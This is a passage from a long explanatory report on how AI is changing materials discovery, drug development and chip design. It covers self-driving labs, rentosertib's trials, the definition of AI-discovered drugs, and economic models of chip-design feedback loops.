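| Gautier, one chemical family | 16 | 15 formed as predicted, all new |
| Narayan, sulfides and selenides | 15 | None formed |
| Prein, database predictions | 16 | 7 made, 6 of them already known |
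| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36 made, including disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 formed, 3 of them entirely new |

The best result in the table, Gautier's, dates from 2015, before GNoME or MatterGen existed. Gautier's group worked on a family of compounds that chemists understand well, did its own calculations of the materials competing with each target, and mostly chose candidates far below the hull. Careful selection within a small field therefore produced much better results than a long list of candidates.

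The Florida results suggest that filters that take little computing could improve the long lists. One existing model predicts from the formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a probability of disorder above 50% formed. Eleven targets had a probability below 20%, were below the hull in one database, and had a structure that was stable against small vibrations in a simulation. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers chose the filters after seeing the outcomes, so the success rate on new targets will probably be lower than eight in eleven.

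The databases also conflict. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. The databases' energies for the same material often differ by more than the margin that separates "stable" from "unstable", so some of the predictions were close to chance.

### How much faster self-driving laboratories learn

Most self-driving laboratories adjust a recipe, such as the temperatures and concentrations for making a solar cell, to get the best result, rather than look for new compounds. After each experiment, they choose the next one using a method called Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts how good each untried recipe would be and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks a recipe that looks likely either to give a good result or to improve the model's predictions.

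The usual measure of the benefit is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments that a baseline method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the number that the system needs:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{baseline}}}{n_{\text{system}}}$$

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected published factors and found values from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

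The baseline is usually random choice, and the cost of that is easy to work out. Each random recipe has a 99% chance of missing the best 1%, so the number of experiments that gives an even chance of hitting it is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

If random search needed about 72 experiments to reach a given result, a self-driving laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12. The factor tends to be higher for recipes with more variables, because random search wastes more experiments on them.

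Chemists do not choose recipes at random, however, and only two of the 33 factors in the review's list involve people. Both are 1.3, the lowest value in the range. In one, human experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and the software took ten. The problem was easy, with only one variable, so the software had little room to do better. The other comes from a study of battery electrolytes, in which random search beat people by a factor of 1.3 and an optimizer beat random search sixfold. If both comparisons used the same target, the optimizer needed about an eighth as many experiments as the people did.

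In a more informative contest, 50 expert chemists and optimization software each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yield was 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software's average was better. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists ever found them. Knowledge of chemistry evidently helps at the beginning and systematic search later on.

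The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one study, a robot searching for tough 3D-printed structures was compared with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The robot beat the grid's best design with 18 times fewer experiments, or 100 instead of 1,800. When the target was the robot's own best result, the factor was 56. But a large factor can accompany a small improvement in the material. After equal numbers of experiments, the robot's best structure was at most about 1.2 times as tough as the baseline's.

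Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments. Most of the others come from replaying old data or from simulations, which are cheaper but leave out broken equipment and bad samples. Only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported any benchmark. Laboratories with disappointing results may well have been less likely to report one, so the true median could be below 6.

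Robots can also run more experiments in a day. One system makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per workday. This gain multiplies with the acceleration factor, but both speed up only the experiments. If experiments take up half of a project, needing a sixth as many makes the whole project only 1.7 times faster, by the speed-up formula used for chip projects.

### The study that MIT disowned

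For a few months, one paper seemed to have measured AI's effect on research across a whole company. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted a preprint about an unnamed American firm with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's summary, the preprint reported that teams with an AI tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. *Nature* covered the paper, and it quickly became a standard reference on AI and science.

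MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. Its *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the preprint's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns about it, and they said nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not publish its review, citing student privacy, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong.

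Therefore, neither the 44% figure nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI helps materials researchers. Forecasts that used the figure need another basis.

No trustworthy study appears to show how much more a materials laboratory discovers with AI than without it, and the remaining evidence is limited. The contest with 50 chemists is sound evidence, but only about choosing the next experiment. Microsoft's coolant, described earlier, shows that AI-assisted screening can lead to a working sample within months, but there was no comparison project. Researchers also use general-purpose models for routine work. Di Gianluca and colleagues had Claude write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns under instruction and search the literature, though they did not measure the time saved.

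### Companies and products in 2026

Investors are already funding the field without such a study. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote the GNoME and A-Lab papers, co-founded Periodic Labs, which announced $300 million of funding in September 2025 to build self-driving laboratories. Lila Sciences, which works on both biology and materials, had raised about $550 million by that autumn. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026.

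All three plan to have AI choose experiments and learn from the results, including the failures, which chemists seldom publish. This is a sensible response to the problems with GNoME and A-Lab, because a model trained on thousands of real syntheses could learn about disorder and slow reactions, which DFT at absolute zero leaves out. But there is little public evidence yet of how well it works. In November 2026 Di Gianluca and colleagues still treated A-Lab's 2023 run as the largest experimental test of database predictions, which suggests none of the three had published a bigger one.

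There also seems to be no product on sale that depends on a crystal first proposed by GNoME or MatterGen. It is too early to call this a failure, because new materials have usually taken ten to twenty years to get from the laboratory to the market. A manufacturer has to find a cheap process, secure the ingredients and show that the material lasts, and a good score on one property doesn't establish any of these. Zeni and colleagues make the same point about their magnet candidates. They used MatterGen to select for magnetic density and secure supply, but not for the ability to stay magnetic when hot or near other magnets, which a practical magnet also needs.

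## Designing drugs and testing them in people

Machine learning can cut the search for a drug molecule from several years to one or two. Testing the molecule in people still takes about ten years, and most candidates fail. As of December 2026, no regulator has approved a drug that an AI system designed, although US regulators are reviewing one that partly fits that description. The best-documented case is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring from the company Insilico Medicine. Insilico's software identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. In September 2026, the drug entered the last trial planned before approval.

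### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, a protein that researchers believe helps to cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the protein and changes its activity. The first molecules they find tend to bind weakly, break down too fast or affect other proteins, so the chemists make and test variants until one is good enough to become the drug candidate. Researchers test it in animals to check for toxicity and estimate a safe dose, then ask a regulator for permission to test it in people. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's failures, puts the usual time from target to first human trial at three to six years.

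The averages below come from BIO's study of 2011 to 2020. It covers 12,728 cases of a drug leaving a phase of development, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*.

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
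| Phase 3 | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four rates gives the 7.9% overall approval rate from the earlier comparison with chips:

$$0.520 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.079$$

The largest share of drug candidates fails in Phase 2 because it is the first real test of the theory behind the drug. Earlier tests use animals, and a mouse with artificially scarred lungs, for example, is often a poor proxy for a patient.

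Trials have not been getting shorter. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years. The gaps between trials grew by three months that year, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that finding enough patients for a trial took a median of more than 16 months.

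### Choosing what to attack

Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico's program PandaOmics searched data on gene activity and protein levels for proteins involved in scarring. It ranked TNIK highest among one group of possible targets. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off, and takes part in several processes that lead to scarring.

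Such a ranking can save researchers months of reading and give them ideas they would have missed. It can't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and it draws on the same kinds of data that other companies have already searched.

Language-model agents have begun to look for biology that nobody has described. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years.

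Credit for the discovery is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

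If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents still carried out a huge search and found something that specialists consider real. That is decent evidence that agents can do this kind of work, though it does little to show that they can decide what is worth looking for on their own. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so any medical use is a guess.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

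A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Chemists want to know the shape because most drugs have to fit into a pocket on the protein's surface. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind developed in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first collects related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to compensate for a change at the other. A neural network uses these clues to work out how the positions relate, and a second part places each amino acid in space. The program then feeds its answer back in and refines it several times. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96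 ångströms for the protein's backbone in a blind contest, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, other proteins or a drug. Like MatterGen, it is a diffusion model. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 428 proteins with small molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in about three quarters of them. Vina, a standard program, did so in about half, even though, unlike AlphaFold 3, it started from the protein's measured shape.

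AlphaFold 3 does not predict how tightly a molecule binds, which chemists also need to know, and it is less accurate on pockets unlike those in its training data. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released in 2025, estimates binding strength. Its developers say it comes close to the accuracy of physics simulations and runs about a thousand times faster. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult set of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. Isomorphic has kept the method secret, so other laboratories cannot easily check the result.

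TNIK was a convenient protein in this respect because, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, it mostly keeps one shape that a drug can bind to. Many proteins flex between several shapes, so a single predicted structure can mislead the chemist.

### Generating molecules and antibodies

Insilico designed rentosertib with Chemistry42, which also uses the propose-and-test loop. Its generative networks propose molecules and improve through reinforcement learning, as Olivecrona's did in 2017. Other programs score each molecule for effectiveness, safety and how easily a chemist could make it. Chemists make the most promising ones and test them in cells and animals.

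*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that rentosertib took roughly 18 months to go from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate. The drug reduced scarring in several organs in animals, whether they swallowed it, inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account, gives an average of 13 months to a candidate across its projects, against 2.5 to 4 years by conventional methods. The saving is probably real, since Insilico has repeated it many times. But the comparison is Insilico's own, and because there is no fixed standard for a candidate, a company can name one sooner by requiring less evidence.

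Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to bind invaders. Drug companies make antibodies that bind a chosen target, and usually find them by immunizing animals or searching enormous libraries of antibodies. Generative models can now design the loops that bind the target. In 2025 the startup Chai Discovery tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of the targets, although an antibody must do more than bind its target to work as a drug.

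Generate:Biomedicines is much further along. It moved an asthma antibody it had engineered with AI into Phase 3 around the end of 2025, before Insilico had reached that phase, according to Patsnap Synapse. Insilico calls rentosertib's trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, but that claim is safer if limited to small molecules.

### Predicting side effects and choosing patients

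Software can also estimate how likely a molecule is to be toxic. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes PrOCTOR, which combines features of a molecule with features of its target. Its "area under the curve" of 0.83 means that, given a random toxic drug and a random safe one, it rates the toxic one as more dangerous 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to rank candidates but far too inaccurate to replace animal tests. Chemistry42 filtered its designs for safety, yet liver toxicity was still one of the most common reasons patients stopped taking rentosertib.

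Other programs forecast whether a trial will succeed. One of them, HINT, uses the molecule, the disease and the rules for who may take part. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for Phase 2 trials and 0.85 for Phase 3. The Phase 3 score is less impressive because F1 favours predictions of success when most trials succeed. At BIO's Phase 3 success rate of 57.8%, a program that predicted success every time would score 0.73. HINT scored lowest on Phase 2, where a good forecast would be most useful.

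Choosing the right patients might help more. By the sample-size rule used earlier for chip projects, a trial needs four times as many people if the average benefit is halved. If a drug works in only half of patients, and software could identify that half from blood tests or genes, a trial could need about 200 people instead of 800. Software can also search health records for people who qualify, which would shorten the 16 months of recruiting. Few companies seem to focus on patient selection so far. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that most of the AI programs IQVIA examined used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known target, and that fewer used it to choose the disease or type of patient.

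### Rentosertib in patients

Insilico finished the first safety tests 30 months after it began looking for a target, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). One Phase 1 trial had 78 healthy participants. The first trial in patients was a Phase 2a trial of 71 people in China, which Xu, Ren and colleagues published in print in June 2025 as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

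| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

The trial mainly tested safety, and Xu and colleagues concluded that patients tolerated the drug well. They attributed few of the serious events to the drug. Still, the group with the best lung results also had the most serious events, seven in 18 patients compared with three in 17 on placebo. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups this small, but it is worth watching for in a larger trial.

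The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 on placebo. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of the field, describes the improvement as rising with the dose. Xu and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. The difference between the groups is 118.7 millilitres, and combining the half-widths of the two intervals gives a rough margin of error:

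$$118.7 \pm \sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} = 118.7 \pm 129.8$$

The true benefit could be between about −11 and 249 millilitres. A large benefit is more likely than none, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for IPF, looked about as good at this stage. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, its advantage over placebo was 95 millilitres, according to *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that two large Phase 3 trials then found no benefit, and that more patients died on the drug than on placebo. Another drug, pamufetinib, protected patients with a similar kind of lung scarring until week 10. After week 16 the effect reversed, and patients on it ended with less lung capacity than the control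 group, according to HCPLive (2026).

Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports a concern from Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the trial, that Insilico's AI had worked through the same pathways, data and animal models as the rest of the industry, which had mostly led to failures in late trials. Rentosertib also gave no extra benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs at the time. Cruwys wanted this explained before anyone ran a bigger trial, since both drugs are about to become cheap and a rival that adds nothing to them would struggle to sell. Competition has since increased, with US regulators approving a third drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025.

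Insilico skipped the usual mid-sized Phase 2b trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time but removes a chance to find out cheaply that the drug doesn't work. The company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) dates the first dose to September 9 and reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

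The Phase 3 trial is conventional and will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks, at about 50 hospitals and clinics. Insilico plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Each site would recruit about one patient every four months, and recruitment would take twice as long as treating each patient. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Proffitt that once a company has its candidate, it moves at the same pace as other drug developers.

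### A likely success and a failure

Zasocitinib may reach pharmacies years before rentosertib. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis that blocks TYK2, an enzyme in the immune system. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning, and sold the drug to the Japanese drugmaker Takeda in a deal valued at $4 billion (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

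Takeda compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), the only TYK2 blocker then on sale for psoriasis. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those on Sotyktu. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib acting more selectively on TYK2 and blocking an inflammatory signal for longer. Nearly 3,000 patients took part in the Phase 3 program, so this evidence is far stronger than rentosertib's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given zasocitinib a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

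Recursion, by contrast, abandoned its drug REC-994 after testing it in patients. The company photographs huge numbers of human cells, some diseased and some healthy, and uses software to find drugs that make the diseased cells look normal. REC-994 was an existing compound that did this for a condition in which malformed blood vessels in the brain can bleed. In September 2024 Recursion announced that patients had tolerated the drug in a mid-stage trial but that there was little evidence of benefit, and its shares fell by more than 10%, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early hints of improvement. The company had used the cells' appearance as a proxy for the drug's effect on patients, but it did not predict the trial's results.

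Trials of Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so Nimbus only needed its software to find a better molecule. Recursion needed its software to get the biology right, which is much harder. Rentosertib depends on software getting both the biology and the molecule right.

### Why "AI-discovered" is disputed

Zasocitinib is also the main reason the definition of "AI-discovered" will matter in 2027. If the FDA approves it, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. Others will object that the target was well known and that much of the design work was physics simulation, which chemists used long before the current wave of AI. Both positions are defensible. There is no official answer because FDA records don't show whether a company used AI, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out.

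Insilico says its AI discovered rentosertib's target, TNIK, but *AI Meets IPF* says that researchers had "long" investigated TNIK. The software's contribution was to connect TNIK with lung scarring. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist quoted in Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*, calls the phrase "discovered by AI" debatable in general and adds that a discovery still has to go through the whole approval process.

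If finding a new use for an existing drug counts as discovering one, the first success has already happened. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Trials supported this, and the FDA approved the use in 2022. The finding was valuable, but it isn't what most people mean by drug discovery.

The statistics also depend on the definition. According to IntuitionLabs, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm, 2026) counted 117 such drugs in human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. An earlier analysis counted ten past Phase 2 by the end of 2023. The true number can't have fallen, so the two counts must have used different rules.

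### Do these drugs succeed more often?

That earlier analysis is still the usual source for claims about success rates. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) looked at the drugs of companies built around AI. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, a rate they gave as 80% to 90%. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, or about 40%. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2.

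The 40% success rate in Phase 2 is based on ten molecules, too few to establish whether it is an improvement. Jayatunga and colleagues considered it in line with historical averages. The data firm PitchBook saw an improvement over a current industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

The pattern makes sense if AI has helped researchers design better molecules but not understand disease much better. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains that Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. But the good Phase 1 results may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI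 companies work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match each AI-designed drug with a conventional one aimed at an equally familiar target.

IQVIA's 2026 figures compare small companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. According to Roland, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than the other companies' programs, and the two groups did equally well in Phase 2. There were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. The sample is again small, and success rates across the industry did not change. Two separate data sets now show AI programs succeeding more often in Phase 1, so the advantage is probably real, though smaller than the 2024 figures suggested.

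The benefit of a higher Phase 1 success rate depends on the later phases. With a Phase 1 rate of 75% and BIO's averages for every later stage, a drug's chance of approval rises from 7.9% to 11%. If the Phase 2 rate also improved to 40%, the chance would be about 16%, but there is no good evidence yet for an improvement in Phase 2.

### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI cut discovery time to zero, the drug would still take seven years, and the project speed-up would be 12/7, or about 1.7.

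Rentosertib's time saving is smaller. Zhavoronkov says that Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. If Insilico had taken four years to find a candidate instead of 18 months, and everything else had gone the same way, the total would have been a little over 13 years. By this estimate, AI made the project about 1.2 times faster, even using Insilico's slowest figure for conventional discovery.

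### Better predictions or faster trials

Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, has argued for years that speed in the laboratory is the wrong goal. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Over part of that period, new methods had let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, so slowness in making and testing molecules was evidently not the main problem.

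Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation. A company screens many candidates with a test, such as a cell culture or a mouse, and takes forward the ones that score best. What matters is the correlation $\rho$ between the test score and how well a drug works in people. In a simplified version, where both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the best-scoring candidate out of $n$ is

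$$Q = \rho \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest score among $n$ candidates, in standard deviations above the average. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.4, screening 1,000 candidates gives a quality of 1.30, and screening ten times as many raises it only to 1.54. Keeping to 1,000 candidates but improving the correlation to 0.5 gives 1.62. To match that with the worse test, the company would have to screen more than 20,000.

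In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, the effect is even larger because successful drugs are so rare. Raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of candidates. AlphaChip had the same difficulty, since no amount of computing could make up for a score that barely predicted timing.

Genetics provides some evidence for the argument. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market if human genetic data linked its target to the disease. No laboratory method that only works faster has had a comparable effect. On Scannell's view, AI could still help a great deal if developers used it to predict results in patients as well as to propose molecules.

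Such software would need more clinical results to learn from, which is a good reason to make trials quicker. One proposal is to combine Phases 2 and 3 and test several drugs within a permanent "platform" trial, where they share hospitals, paperwork and a placebo group. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses the example of a platform for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. It assumes that a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial with 160 patients per drug takes 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for the usual sequence. Adding a drug costs about 21 million dollars. In the 12-year illustration, the shorter trial would save about 3.6 years, making the project 1.4 times as fast even if discovery did not improve. If discovery were also instant, the drug would take about 3.4 years, and the project would be 3.5 times as fast.

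The ALS trial followed patients for only six months before its main comparison, though, and pamufetinib shows that a short trial of a lung drug can be badly misleading. For slower diseases, cutting the time when nobody is taking the drug would be safer than shortening follow-up. Companies could plan the next trial before the last one ends, open more sites and use software to find patients sooner. Insilico's schedule allows 26 months for recruiting, and filling the trial in half that time would bring rentosertib's results forward by about a year.

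## Whether better chip design speeds up AI itself

AI runs on chips, so a new chip can help design the next one, whereas a new drug does not help find the next drug. Ricursive Intelligence, a startup founded by AlphaChip's lead authors, expects this loop to speed up AI. There is little evidence of this so far. A chip takes months to manufacture and longer to produce in quantity, however quickly it is designed, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The loop could still become important if AI takes over most of the research behind chips, including research on how to manufacture them.

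### Three loops with different delays

*Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by the investor Radical Ventures, gives the simplest version of the argument: AI designs better chips, those chips make more powerful AI possible, and that AI designs even better chips, so the gains compound.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps develop better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more factories, which make more chips.

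Software improvements take effect soonest, because a company can use a new training method in its next model. Improvements in chip technology take months, since a factory has to make the new chips, and improvements in chip production take years, since somebody has to build the factory first. Davidson and colleagues expect the two hardware loops to start gradually, but think they could eventually become very fast.

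Most of the evidence so far is about chip design, which is only part of the chip-technology loop. The rest is research on manufacturing, such as finding ways to print smaller transistors. A design agent can make more efficient use of the transistors a factory offers, but it cannot make them smaller.

### What the chip-design startups have shown

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini launched Ricursive in December 2025 with $35 million. In January 2026 it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). It had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*.

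Goldie told VKTR that chips are "the fuel for progress in AI" and that slow chip design is holding the field back. Ricursive wants to cut design from years to weeks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the founders describe a move from "fabless" to "designless" companies. Many chip companies are already fabless, meaning they own no factory, and a designless company would not need a design team either.

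Cost may limit this as much as time does. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a chip for a 3 nm process at 600 to 650 million dollars, of which roughly 50% to 70% is labour. If AI did all of that work for free, the design would still cost 180 to 325 million dollars, too much for most companies.

Ricursive Intelligence's main public result is a language model, Ripple, which it released in November 2026. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that a variant of the model runs the company's chip-design platform. Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of working at a computer's command line, slightly better than an American open model almost eight times its size. Ricursive puts the whole cost of developing it at 32 million dollars. But the company does not appear to have announced a finished chip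 or published how long its platform takes to design one. Its engineers fitted the model to Nvidia's existing chips, so the benefits so far have come from adapting AI to hardware rather than from designing better hardware for AI.

The same release shows why the software loop has a head start. Ricursive's engineers tried changes to the model's structure and training data on small models. Their final recipe predicted code as well as the published recipe they started from, using as little as one-sixteenth of the computing. If chips double in performance every two years, they take eight years to improve that much. The comparison overstates the software gain, because one of the changes was to train on much more code and the test measured only code. Still, Ricursive achieved this within about a year of its launch, without making any hardware.

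The rival startup Architect Labs has shown more on the hardware side. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, a chip design for running AI models. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system then designed and fully verified the circuit in under two weeks. As with Jalapeño, the reported time depends on the starting point, and the two weeks exclude the time spent writing the specification. Redwood runs AI models on a reprogrammable chip, and the company says it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar machines. Nobody has manufactured Redwood, so any errors in the design have not yet required a respin.

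Companies like these may also find it hard to get data. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the business, notes that most real designs stay inside the chip companies. Those companies are less willing to share data with a startup that delivers finished chips, because it looks like a competitor. According to the analysis, such startups are therefore likely to take longer to earn money than firms that sell design agents or training tasks for models. The analysis also gives a more optimistic picture of the present than the survey evidence does, describing AI as already shortening design cycles of 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

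### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Whether the loop can feed on itself depends on how quickly chips become harder to improve. Economists often describe this with an equation for the growth rate $g$ of a technology:

$$g = \alpha A^{-\beta} \times S$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $S$ is the research effort. The term $\alpha A^{-\beta}$ is research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. If $\beta$ is above zero, productivity falls as the technology advances, and it falls faster when $\beta$ is larger.

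The best-known measurements are for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers, as a working-paper version explains (Bloom and colleagues, 2017). The exact figure is uncertain, since other ways of counting the industry's spending give increases of between 8 and 26 times.

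Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this should surprise nobody, because a doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as one in 1970. On this view, it is odd to call ideas "harder" to find because a doubling takes more people. That is a fair complaint about the title, and Bloom and colleagues themselves say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate in some ways. The objection doesn't affect the equation, though, because the feedback argument is also about growth rates.

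From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew by about 35% a year (with continuous compounding) and research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\beta = \frac{7}{35} = 0.2$$

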